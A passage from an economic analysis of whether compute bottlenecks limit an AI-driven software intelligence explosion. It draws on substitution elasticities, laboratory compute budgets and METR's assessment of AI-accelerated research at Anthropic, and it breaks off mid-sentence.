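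The new condition includes all three of Whitfill and Wu's conditions as special cases. Setting β to 1 gives their condition for σ below 1, setting it to 0 gives their condition for σ above 1, and values in between give their condition for σ equal to 1, with β in place of γ. If a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, a σ of 0.5 and a β of 0.5, its research effort grows in the long run as the square root of its labor. To an observer who knew only the laboratory's chips and labor, this would look like a Cobb-Douglas function, with an effective elasticity of 1.

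The derivation uses a single number for two kinds of efficiency. Many experiments consist of training models, while AI researchers are trained models being run, and a new method can make one more efficient without the other. Suppose each has its own efficiency, σ is below 1, and φ is below 1 for both. Progress then runs away only if φ + λ exceeds 1 for both. Even then, experiments may lag behind labor for a long time if their efficiency improves more slowly, and this lag has much the same effect as a higher β.

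The derivation also assumes that AI does all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the stage before that, when some tasks still need humans and other tasks can't easily substitute for them. At that stage, more efficient AI provides more labor for the automated tasks, but only more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that humans have to do. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether human labor or compute would run short first.

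Growth cannot continue forever outside the model either, since algorithms will eventually approach physical and computational limits. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a burst of progress from better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

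### How much absorption the estimates of r allow

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Progress could run away with a β of up to 0.17 if r is 1.2, and up to 0.47 if r is 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would not run away even if the compute bottleneck were fully relieved.

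Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Each year, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while algorithms became about three times as efficient. If compute has a weight of two thirds, r is just under 1. Cunningham and colleagues get an r of 1 in their 2026 calibration by assuming that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year.

The result depends heavily on the measure of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year for the whole process of developing a model. With inputs still tripling each year, that would give an r of 2.1. They also cite a rate of 1.5-fold a year for the early, general stage of training at small scale, which would give only 0.4. Small experiments may therefore not fully relieve the compute bottleneck, because a laboratory could achieve a low β while the compute needed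 per experiment falls too slowly.

Past data could bias estimates of r in either direction. Chan and colleagues point out that software and compute improved together, so some gains credited to software may have required more compute, which would make the estimated r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, which could make r too low.

Chan and colleagues' own projection shows how much depends on β. They average the estimates for the three fields, ignore limits on compute and assume that efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months. After full automation, the pace of progress then rises tenfold in about a year and a half. Extending their calculation to a laboratory whose research effort grows only as fast as its experiments gives very different times:

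| β | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 years |
| 0.1 | 2.1 years |
| 0.2 | 4.6 years |
| 0.28 or more | never |

This extension is new and keeps the same initial doubling time in every row. Since nobody has measured β to within 0.1, the published estimates of r can't establish whether progress would run away.

Ho and Whitfill reached a more pessimistic conclusion by treating research as Cobb-Douglas, with σ equal to 1 and a weight of two thirds on compute. If only labor grows, they divide r by three, which puts all of their estimates below 1. This again assumes full absorption (β = 1). If better methods also allow more experiments, the multiplier for r is 1 − (2/3)β instead of one third. At an r of 1.9, progress would run away for any β below 0.71, compared with 0.47 when σ is below 1. With a higher σ, progress can therefore run away despite more absorption,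 but the outcome still depends on β.

### The dispute over ρ

The other way to judge σ is to reason from the nature of AI research and from other industries. Epoch AI bases its case for a strong bottleneck on the manufacturing estimate, a ρ of −0.4. It expects a ρ this low to stop an acceleration before efficiency has improved tenfold. Davidson, who prefers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 in his analysis for Forethought, couldn't work out how Epoch AI got the tenfold figure.

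Davidson also relies on the difference between the short run and the long run. Most economic estimates measure what happens soon after a company adds workers to the same machines. Over longer periods, companies redesign production around whatever they have most of, and ρ appears closer to 0. Redesigning a factory can take decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their own work within days or weeks. That seems optimistic if the new way of working needs testing, since the tests would have to wait for the same chips.

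He also argues that estimates based on adding workers miss the value of having better ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one. If ρ is −0.4, even unlimited labor could speed up progress by at most a factor of six, so either ρ is higher or better researchers speed up progress in ways that more researchers can't. The survey is small and its respondents were guessing about a situation nobody has experienced, but the objection also applies to Whitfill and Wu, who treat all employees as equally skilled.

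Davidson's last argument is that research needs only one successful route. A laboratory could learn from smaller experiments, improve the software around a finished model, or have models generate their own training data. If one route runs short of compute, the laboratory can switch to another. The argument is reasonable, but it also requires the remaining routes to offer enough improvement to sustain progress, which Davidson does not try to measure.

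Critics drew a stronger objection to a low ρ from the field's history. Compute for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that helped start the current AI boom, while labor has grown perhaps a thousandfold. If the two had mattered equally in 2012 and ρ were −0.4, compute would now account for only about 1% of the cost of research. Ho and Whitfill put its actual share at about two thirds. Davidson agreed that this counts against the simple formula when it uses raw compute.

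The growth of compute doesn't by itself rule out a shortage of near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed much less. Davidson guesses that effective labor has grown about tenfold over the past decade, allowing for duplicated work and less skilled recruits. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant and both inputs started with equal weight, a ρ of −0.4 would give compute a share of about 72% today, close to Ho and Whitfill's figure. The equal starting weight is an assumption, so this is a consistency check, not an estimate.

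Another objection is a thought experiment in which OpenAI's employees think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as its median one today. One critic expected progress to be perhaps ten times slower, and saw no reason why the benefits of faster, better researchers should stop at exactly today's level. The CES formula predicts that these benefits diminish gradually rather than stop abruptly. With a ρ of −0.4, a tenth of the labor makes progress about four times slower, and ten times the labor makes it 2.4 times faster. The thought experiment is therefore a better argument against an extremely low ρ than against a moderate one.

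Some of the disagreement about ρ is really about β. Davidson says that if experiments need less compute, one could either raise ρ or keep it the same and replace compute with the number of experiments. Either is reasonable, but doing both counts the same effect twice. He estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks (a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware).

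Experiments inside laboratories could narrow the range. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers random compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also randomizing labor, using AI agents to keep the cost down. As a cheaper option, they propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Answers about doubling labor would have to be very precise, however. If labor and compute have equal weight, doubling labor raises progress by 33% when σ is 0.5 and by 41% when σ is 1, a difference few managers could judge reliably. Ten times the labor would multiply progress by 1.8 and 3.2 respectively, which managers would find easier to tell apart. Managers at laboratories that use AI agents heavily may soon be able to answer from experience.

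## What laboratories did with compute as methods improved

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used steadily better methods since 2023, and the public parts of their budgets show that their spending on research compute rose steeply over the same period. This rules out the simplest prediction, that better methods would leave laboratories needing fewer chips, but it doesn't show how much of the rise the better methods caused.

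Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold efficiency gain each year covers pre-training and is a rough middle value among the published rates. A newer figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* covers serving customers. In the year to late 2026, the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. Some of this gain may come from better chip designs rather than software.

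### OpenAI's budget from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on computing in 2024. The estimate that $5 billion of this went to research and development depends on how many years OpenAI spread one cost over. Press reports gave $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research compute cost $2 billion and the research and development total $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, that total would be $7 billion.

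Most of the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs probably went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that the GPT-4.5 run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give a cost of $400 million to $500 million.

OpenAI's computing power grew much faster than its budget in 2024 and 2025. Its data centers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so Epoch AI estimates that computing power grew 17-fold over those two years.

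Serving customers used a growing share of these chips. Research and development received about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but only about half of its computing power in 2025. Total computing power grew so quickly, however, that the amount available for research still roughly tripled in 2025. If methods also became three times as efficient, OpenAI could have done about nine times as much research of the kind it was doing a year earlier.

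Spending on research compute rose less, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, partly because computing power became cheaper. The Jevons effect concerns how much of a resource people use, so the tripling in computing power is the better measure, though a rougher one. Growth seems to have continued in 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If research again received half, it would get about $25 billion.

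### What the Chinese developers' budgets add

MiniMax and Z.ai published their research spending when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. All three companies spent less than half of this money on final training runs, so heavy spending on experiments isn't limited to the largest laboratories.

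Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's share, 22.6%, was more than twice OpenAI's. But much of the difference comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, roughly the same as Z.ai's.

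These figures cover about one year for each company, so they show how the companies divided their compute but not how the division changed when methods improved. A laboratory that uses 90% of its compute for experiments might be running many small ones or a few very large ones.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth rate at threefold a year.

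Research received most of this money. Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's projections to estimate that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent at least $4.45 billion on research compute in those six months, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025.

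Anthropic's spending on compute grew faster in the third quarter than the amount of computation it got. Compute costs rose from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion in three months, or from 48% of revenue to 58%. About half of the $9.9 billion went to short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term ones, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. If the premium were 50%, the same computation would have cost about $8.2 billion at long-term prices.

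A company that pays extra for half of its compute must expect a lot from additional chips, which busy chips alone wouldn't show. But Anthropic might have wanted the extra chips mainly to serve customers, as its revenue rose by 47% in the same quarter.

Anthropic also spent years building software to use its chips more efficiently by assigning each job to the most suitable of several types of chip (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). At the same time, it committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure, about 14 years' worth at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic evidently didn't expect efficiency gains to reduce its need for compute.

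The accounts also help estimate when a Jevons effect would occur, which depends on compute's share of research costs. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on all its staff in the third quarter, including many who do no research. If at least half of its compute went to research, as in the first half of the year, compute made up at least 74% of research costs. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a Jevons effect then requires η, the response of research to a fall in its cost, to be above about 1.2, compared with 1.5 in the earlier example, where compute and labor cost the same. A laboratory with Anthropic's costs would therefore need to expand its research by only slightly more, proportionally, than the cost of research falls.

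### GPT-5's smaller training run

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the most informative case because it links a specific compute-saving method to a specific model. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 very likely used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but still outperformed it on many tasks, such as coding.

The saving came from post-training, which follows pre-training and teaches a model how to use what it has learned. Until 2024, most laboratories used about a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then found ways to train models to reason at length before answering. With these methods, tripling the computation used for post-training helped at least as much as tripling it for pre-training, and took far less extra computation because post-training started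 out so much smaller.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the new methods could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The total cost would fall from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold cut in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the test used to compare the models.

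OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose by about $4 billion in the same period, over twenty times the $180 million saved in this example. Even if GPT-4.5's run cost $500 million, saving all of it would have paid for only an eighth of the increase. OpenAI must have paid for most of the additional research with new money. If OpenAI spread its 2024 research costs over four years, the increase would be only $2 billion, but that is still much more than the run could have saved.

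Epoch AI thinks experiments took up much of the additional compute. Researchers had to test many ways of scaling up post-training, and each test meant running a model through large numbers of practice tasks, which they also had to create. Epoch AI therefore thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, although its final training run took less. It inferred this from the budget and from how post-training works, since OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown by project.

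Some of the saving may also have come from counting computation elsewhere. A laboratory can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and that computation is then counted under research instead of the smaller model's final run. Epoch AI raises this as a general difficulty in measuring training compute and does not say that OpenAI did it for GPT-5.

### Relief that may not have lasted

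OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it didn't because experiments at that size would have taken more time or compute than it had. OpenAI was under time pressure because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

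If this explanation is right, it supports both sides of the dispute about near-frontier experiments. The experiments apparently had to use models close in size to the one OpenAI planned to release, as people who doubt that the compute bottleneck can be relieved argue. But OpenAI reduced the compute they needed by choosing a smaller model to release. Under Whitfill and Wu's formula, the number of near-frontier experiments rose because research compute grew while the frontier training run shrank.

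By Epoch AI's round numbers, $5 billion would pay for about 25 runs at GPT-4.5's cost, while $9 billion would pay for about 400 runs at the lower cost. The real gain was certainly smaller, because OpenAI spent much more than $2 million on GPT-5's post-training if it scaled the method as far as it could. Still, the cost per run fell, whereas Amodei described training runs that cost more and more.

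Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but they didn't always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, did not clearly outperform its rivals. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years, so the company could probably run several times as many experiments at the size of its leading models, even though serving customers took up a larger share of its chips.

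Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, laboratories could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that cost $2 million would cost $200 million eight months later, as much as GPT-4.5's pre-training in the example. Once post-training is no longer a small part of the total cost, a laboratory can't scale it further without a much larger final run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. So a method that makes the final run cheaper for one generation of models may relieve the shortage of compute for experiments for only about a year.

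### Studies of training energy

In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) asked whether more efficient chips and algorithms had reduced the energy developers use to train models. They started with 897 notable AI models from Epoch AI's database and found enough information to estimate the training time of 234.

For 131 of these models, developers reported how long training lasted and how many chips it used. For the other 103, Morand and colleagues estimated chip-hours by dividing the number of arithmetic operations by the chip's speed, which they assumed was 27% of its peak. They then estimated electricity use from the chips' maximum power and added the data center's overhead. For GPT-4, this gives 57 million chip-hours and about 33 gigawatt-hours.

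The energy used to train a model rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025, although newer chips performed far more operations per unit of energy. Developers who used more efficient chips also tended to use more energy in total. Morand and colleagues take this as a sign of a rebound effect, in which developers use efficiency gains to train larger models.

The results for chips fit a Jevons effect but don't establish one. Chips became more efficient and training runs grew every year, so the two trends would be correlated even if efficiency had no influence on size. Investors' growing enthusiasm for AI would produce the same pattern.

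The results for algorithms are weaker still. Morand and colleagues measure software efficiency by operations per parameter, and count a lower number as more efficient. By the rule that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, this number is six times the number of training tokens. The Chinchilla scaling law saved computation by shifting it from larger models to more training text, but this measure would count that change as a loss of efficiency. The measure therefore can't show whether better algorithms led developers to use more energy.

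The study also leaves out the experiments that precede a final run. Morand and colleagues cite research showing that these experiments can make up at least half of a model's total environmental footprint. A study limited to final runs would have counted GPT-5 as a saving and missed the growth in the rest of OpenAI's research budget.

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They also note that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite the company's efficiency improvements. The emissions figure is limited evidence about AI training because it covers Google's whole business, much of which has nothing to do with training AI.

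### What laboratories would have spent anyway

No laboratory has published what it would have spent if its methods had not improved, and the size of the rebound depends almost entirely on that figure. The table uses OpenAI's projected spending of $9 billion for 2025 and assumes that better methods cut the cost of the same research by two thirds. Chip prices are the same in every row.

| Spending without better methods | Potential saving | Actual saving | Rebound |
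|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $3.3 billion | −$4 billion | 220% |
| $7 billion | $4.7 billion | −$2 billion | 143% |
| $9 billion | $6 billion | $0 | 100% |
| $12 billion | $8 billion | $3 billion | 63% |

The first row is based on the assumption that OpenAI would have kept its 2024 budget without better methods, so they account for all of the growth. A simple comparison of spending and efficiency relies on the same assumption and gives a strong Jevons effect. In the last row, spending still rises from $5 billion to $9 billion, but it would have been $3 billion higher without better methods.

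Several other changes, including revenue growth, would have raised budgets even with the old methods. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months.

Outside money also became easier to get. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth, although laboratories plan to spend far more than they earn. In one deal, several banks and the investment firm Blackstone will pay for $63 billion of chips for Anthropic to lease, and the chip supplier Broadcom will cover the losses if Anthropic defaults.

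Competition gives laboratories another reason to spend, because a company that saves compute while its rivals buy more may fall behind. Tadepalli argues that if AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, the company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. It would then use more compute for research even if each experiment needed as much compute as before.

Better methods produce better models, which bring in customers and investors, whose money buys more chips. Some of the growth in revenue is therefore a result of efficiency gains, and the compute it pays for belongs in the industry's rebound. Subtracting all the compute growth funded by revenue would leave that part out. But models also improved because laboratories bought more chips, so the published accounts aren't enough to determine how much of the revenue growth came from better methods.

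The same difficulty weakens Matthew Barnett's case that better algorithms raise spending, but the budgets are more useful as evidence against the opposite view, that better methods reduced demand for research compute. If they did, the other causes must have raised demand by more than the whole observed increase. That is possible, given how fast revenue grew, but no laboratory has reported cutting its research compute because its methods improved.

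### The missing number of experiments

A complete answer about spending would still leave the dispute about relief and absorption open. A budget is the number of experiments multiplied by their average cost, and laboratories publish only the total. OpenAI's spending rose 1.8-fold while methods became perhaps three times as efficient. If chip prices had stayed the same, any of these outcomes would fit:

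| What happened to experiments | Number of experiments | Cost of each | Absorption share (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stayed at the same capability | 5.4 times as many | One third | 0 |
| They stayed at the same raw size | 1.8 times as many | Unchanged | 1 |
| They grew with the budget | Unchanged | 1.8 times as much | 1.5 |

The first row would mean that better methods had greatly eased the compute bottleneck. In the last row, OpenAI spent $4 billion more and ran no more experiments, though each one was much more capable. The budget also grew for other reasons, so even a count of experiments would give only the apparent β, which includes any growth in experiment size that came from new funding.

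Laboratories have begun to publish a little more about how they use compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how laboratories allocate it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, and AI-led research about 12%. These figures divide compute by purpose, so they do not show how large the experiments were.

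To measure absorption, outsiders would need to know how many experiments a laboratory ran in each size range, how large its final runs were and how efficient its methods had become. Several years of these figures would show whether experiments shrink relative to the final run as methods improve. Laboratories would also have to mark which experiments were informative enough to change a decision. They could publish totals for each range without revealing what any experiment tested.

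A laboratory could measure the rebound by comparing its own teams. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to train language models but does nothing for video models. Revenue, funding and competition affect both teams' budgets, so comparing how their requests for chips change would give better evidence of the method's effect than the company's total spending. The laboratory would need to record what each team asks for and how highly it ranks each request, because a team's use can't rise when all the chips are taken. It would also need to check that the video team wasn't asking for more chips just to keep up with the language team.

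## Evidence from a laboratory where AI does part of the research

In autumn 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI contributes to research and how many more experiments it leads researchers to run. Laboratories' budgets can't show either. The METR staff concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Three weeks later, Karthik Tadepalli replied that the speedup was partly due to research compute.

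### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. The team saw test results for unreleased models but didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

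The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. METR's final estimate is about 2 for well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

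METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, says the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI. Publishing the evidence might not settle the question, because METR thinks much of it has several plausible interpretations.

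*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread of short posts started that year, offers a rival explanation. In a post about METR's findings, the writer points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models rose by a similar factor in late 2025, which could be because Anthropic adopted the same training technique later. This would fit METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, but METR's evidence that AI has since become the main cause is not public.

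### What METR says about experiment compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli points out that faster growth in research compute might still explain it. A laboratory can run many more experiments without making its final training runs any larger.

METR also found no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

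Tadepalli accepts this finding but thinks it holds because Anthropic can keep adding research compute. A laboratory that expects large chip deliveries may foresee no bottleneck even if its research would slow down without them. The public part of METR's finding therefore doesn't show how much AI labor could speed up research on a fixed stock of chips, or whether more efficient methods have eased the compute shortage.

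### How Tadepalli divides the credit

Tadepalli takes his formula for the pace of research, labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Labor here measures speed, so a fourfold increase means employees do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains why the exponents add to 1. If researchers worked four times as fast and had four times the compute for experiments, research should also go four times as fast.

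Suppose AI makes researchers k times as productive while the number of chips stays the same. Research then speeds up by a factor of k^0.55. Each chip also becomes more valuable, because researchers have more ideas ready to test. In Greenblatt's model, the marginal value of compute is proportional to (labor/compute)^0.55, so it also rises by a factor of k^0.55.

If chips have a constant price and every unit of progress is worth the same, the laboratory keeps adding chips until their marginal value falls back to that price. This happens when research compute is also k times what it would otherwise have been. Research is then k times as fast (k^0.55 × k^0.45 = k).

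With k = 4, for example, faster researchers multiply the pace by 2.14 and the added compute multiplies it by another 1.87. On a log scale, labor accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. This attributes 44% of the whole acceleration to AI, 36% to research compute, and the remaining 20% to other causes.

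Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgment. He finds it somewhat plausible that labor's exponent is 0.7 and compute's is 0.3, or the reverse. AI's share would be 56% in the first case and 24% in the second. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

Remarks by Anthropic's staff support the idea that AI raises demand for experiments. One said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which of them work, and another said that Anthropic's Claude models let researchers try many more experiments at once. A researcher said that writing code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were.

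Demand for chips may rise further if the additional ideas are worse than the old ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. A laboratory with such agents can test more ideas but may need more experiments to find each one that works.

### How productive researchers would have to be

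Estimates of researchers' productivity offer a rough check on Tadepalli's argument. Greenblatt thinks about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs. For overall progress to be twice as fast, algorithms then have to improve 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. This requires AI to make researchers about 5.3 times as productive if research compute stays on its old path, but only 2.5 times as productive if research compute grows in proportion to their productivity.

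Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimates that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding once took half of researchers' time and their other work got no faster, productivity would have risen by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to 2.5 because AI probably speeds up less important code the most. If AI also writes longer code for the same job, the figure could be close to 2.

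Kwa's estimate matches what Tadepalli's argument requires, but it leaves out help with other tasks and any gains after June. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report a much larger gain of about 12 times. By Greenblatt's formula, that gain would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast without extra research compute, and over eight times as fast if compute had grown in proportion. METR's measurements are hard to reconcile with the second figure.

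Cotra thinks a roughly tenfold gain may be necessary by now, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. But self-reports can be badly wrong. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

### If additional chips cost more

Tadepalli concedes that chips probably don't have a constant price. A laboratory has to buy additional research compute or take it from training and serving customers, and both become more expensive as it needs more. The table extends his calculation to rising prices, assuming researchers are four times as productive.

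| Price of an additional chip each time research compute doubles | Growth in research compute | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times as high | 2.0 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5 times as high | 1.5 times | 81% | 64% |
| 4 times as high | 1.3 times | 85% | 68% |

The joint effect is the combined speed-up from more productive researchers and additional compute. The last column assumes that this effect makes up 80% of the acceleration. According to Barlark, Tadepalli found that AI's share reaches 80% only if the price rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling, which agrees with the third row.

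Anthropic paid a premium for short-term contracts in the third quarter, so the second row may be more realistic than the first. The company hasn't published the size of the premium.

A laboratory may also need time to move chips to research. Tadepalli calculates that AI could account for 80% of the joint effect only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. He finds this hard to believe because he expects leading laboratories to review their compute allocation monthly.

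Anthropic's accounts suggest that the adjustment was incomplete. Its compute spending grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025, to roughly $6.8 billion, of which about 60% went to research and development. At that growth rate, spending would have reached about $8 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2026. You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion that quarter. Even if Anthropic had stopped serving customers and spent all of this on research, its research spending would have been only about double the trend, whereas the full adjustment requires at least a 2.5-fold increase.

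A more realistic guess is that research compute reached 1.5 times its trend. By Greenblatt's formula, this would explain about 20% of a 2.5-fold research speed-up, again measured in logarithms. If compute and AI together account for 80%, that leaves 60% for AI. This is only a rough estimate, because the 2025 spending figure comes from projections and dollars are an imperfect measure of computation. It still suggests that Tadepalli's argument is right in direction, but that 36% probably overstates compute's contribution.

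### If labor and compute are complements

METR's number would be easier to defend if labor mattered far more than compute. Tadepalli considers a weight of 90% for labor and 10% for compute implausible, because laboratories spend less on staff than on research compute. At Anthropic, staff made up at most about 26% of research costs in the third quarter of 2026. Using 26% as labor's weight would reduce AI's part of the acceleration to 21%. But labor's share of costs understates its importance if laboratories can't hire as many good researchers as they want.

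Tadepalli thinks the staff remarks suggest that researchers and chips are complements. If so, faster researchers raise the value of another chip by more, so a laboratory keeps adding chips even at much higher prices. According to Barlark, AI's share of the joint effect then stays below 75% even if the price quadruples with each doubling.

Dividing the credit between labor and compute also becomes partly arbitrary. In the CES formula with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, quadrupling either labor or compute alone makes research 1.6 times as fast. Quadrupling both makes it four times as fast, although 1.6 × 1.6 is only about 2.6. The remaining factor of about 1.6 comes from increasing both together, and there is no better reason to credit it to one input than to the other.

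Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effect of additional compute because the compute became useful only once AI could supply more experiments. METR's 80% would then be the share of the acceleration that would disappear without AI. Tadepalli's 44% is how much AI would have achieved on the chips Anthropic would have used for research anyway, and it is the more relevant figure for the compute bottleneck.

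The choice could also affect Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI has plausibly caused, and excludes acceleration from compute or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Tadepalli sees his result as a reason to favor regulations that restrict research compute.

### Why this is not a Jevons effect

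A Jevons effect begins when each experiment needs fewer chips. In Tadepalli's argument, each experiment needs as many chips as before, but demand for chips rises because AI makes it cheaper to devise, program and interpret experiments. The equivalent in the iron trade would be a fall in wages that made iron cheaper. Customers would buy more iron, so the industry would burn more coal even if furnaces became no more efficient.

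The quantities s, σ and η from the condition for a Jevons effect also show when cheaper labor raises demand for chips. Suppose wages and chip prices stay constant and researchers become 1% more productive. Progress becomes (1−s)% cheaper, so the laboratory buys (1−s)·η percent more of it and needs more chips. It also replaces some compute with the cheaper labor, which reduces demand for chips by (1−s)·σ percent. The overall change is

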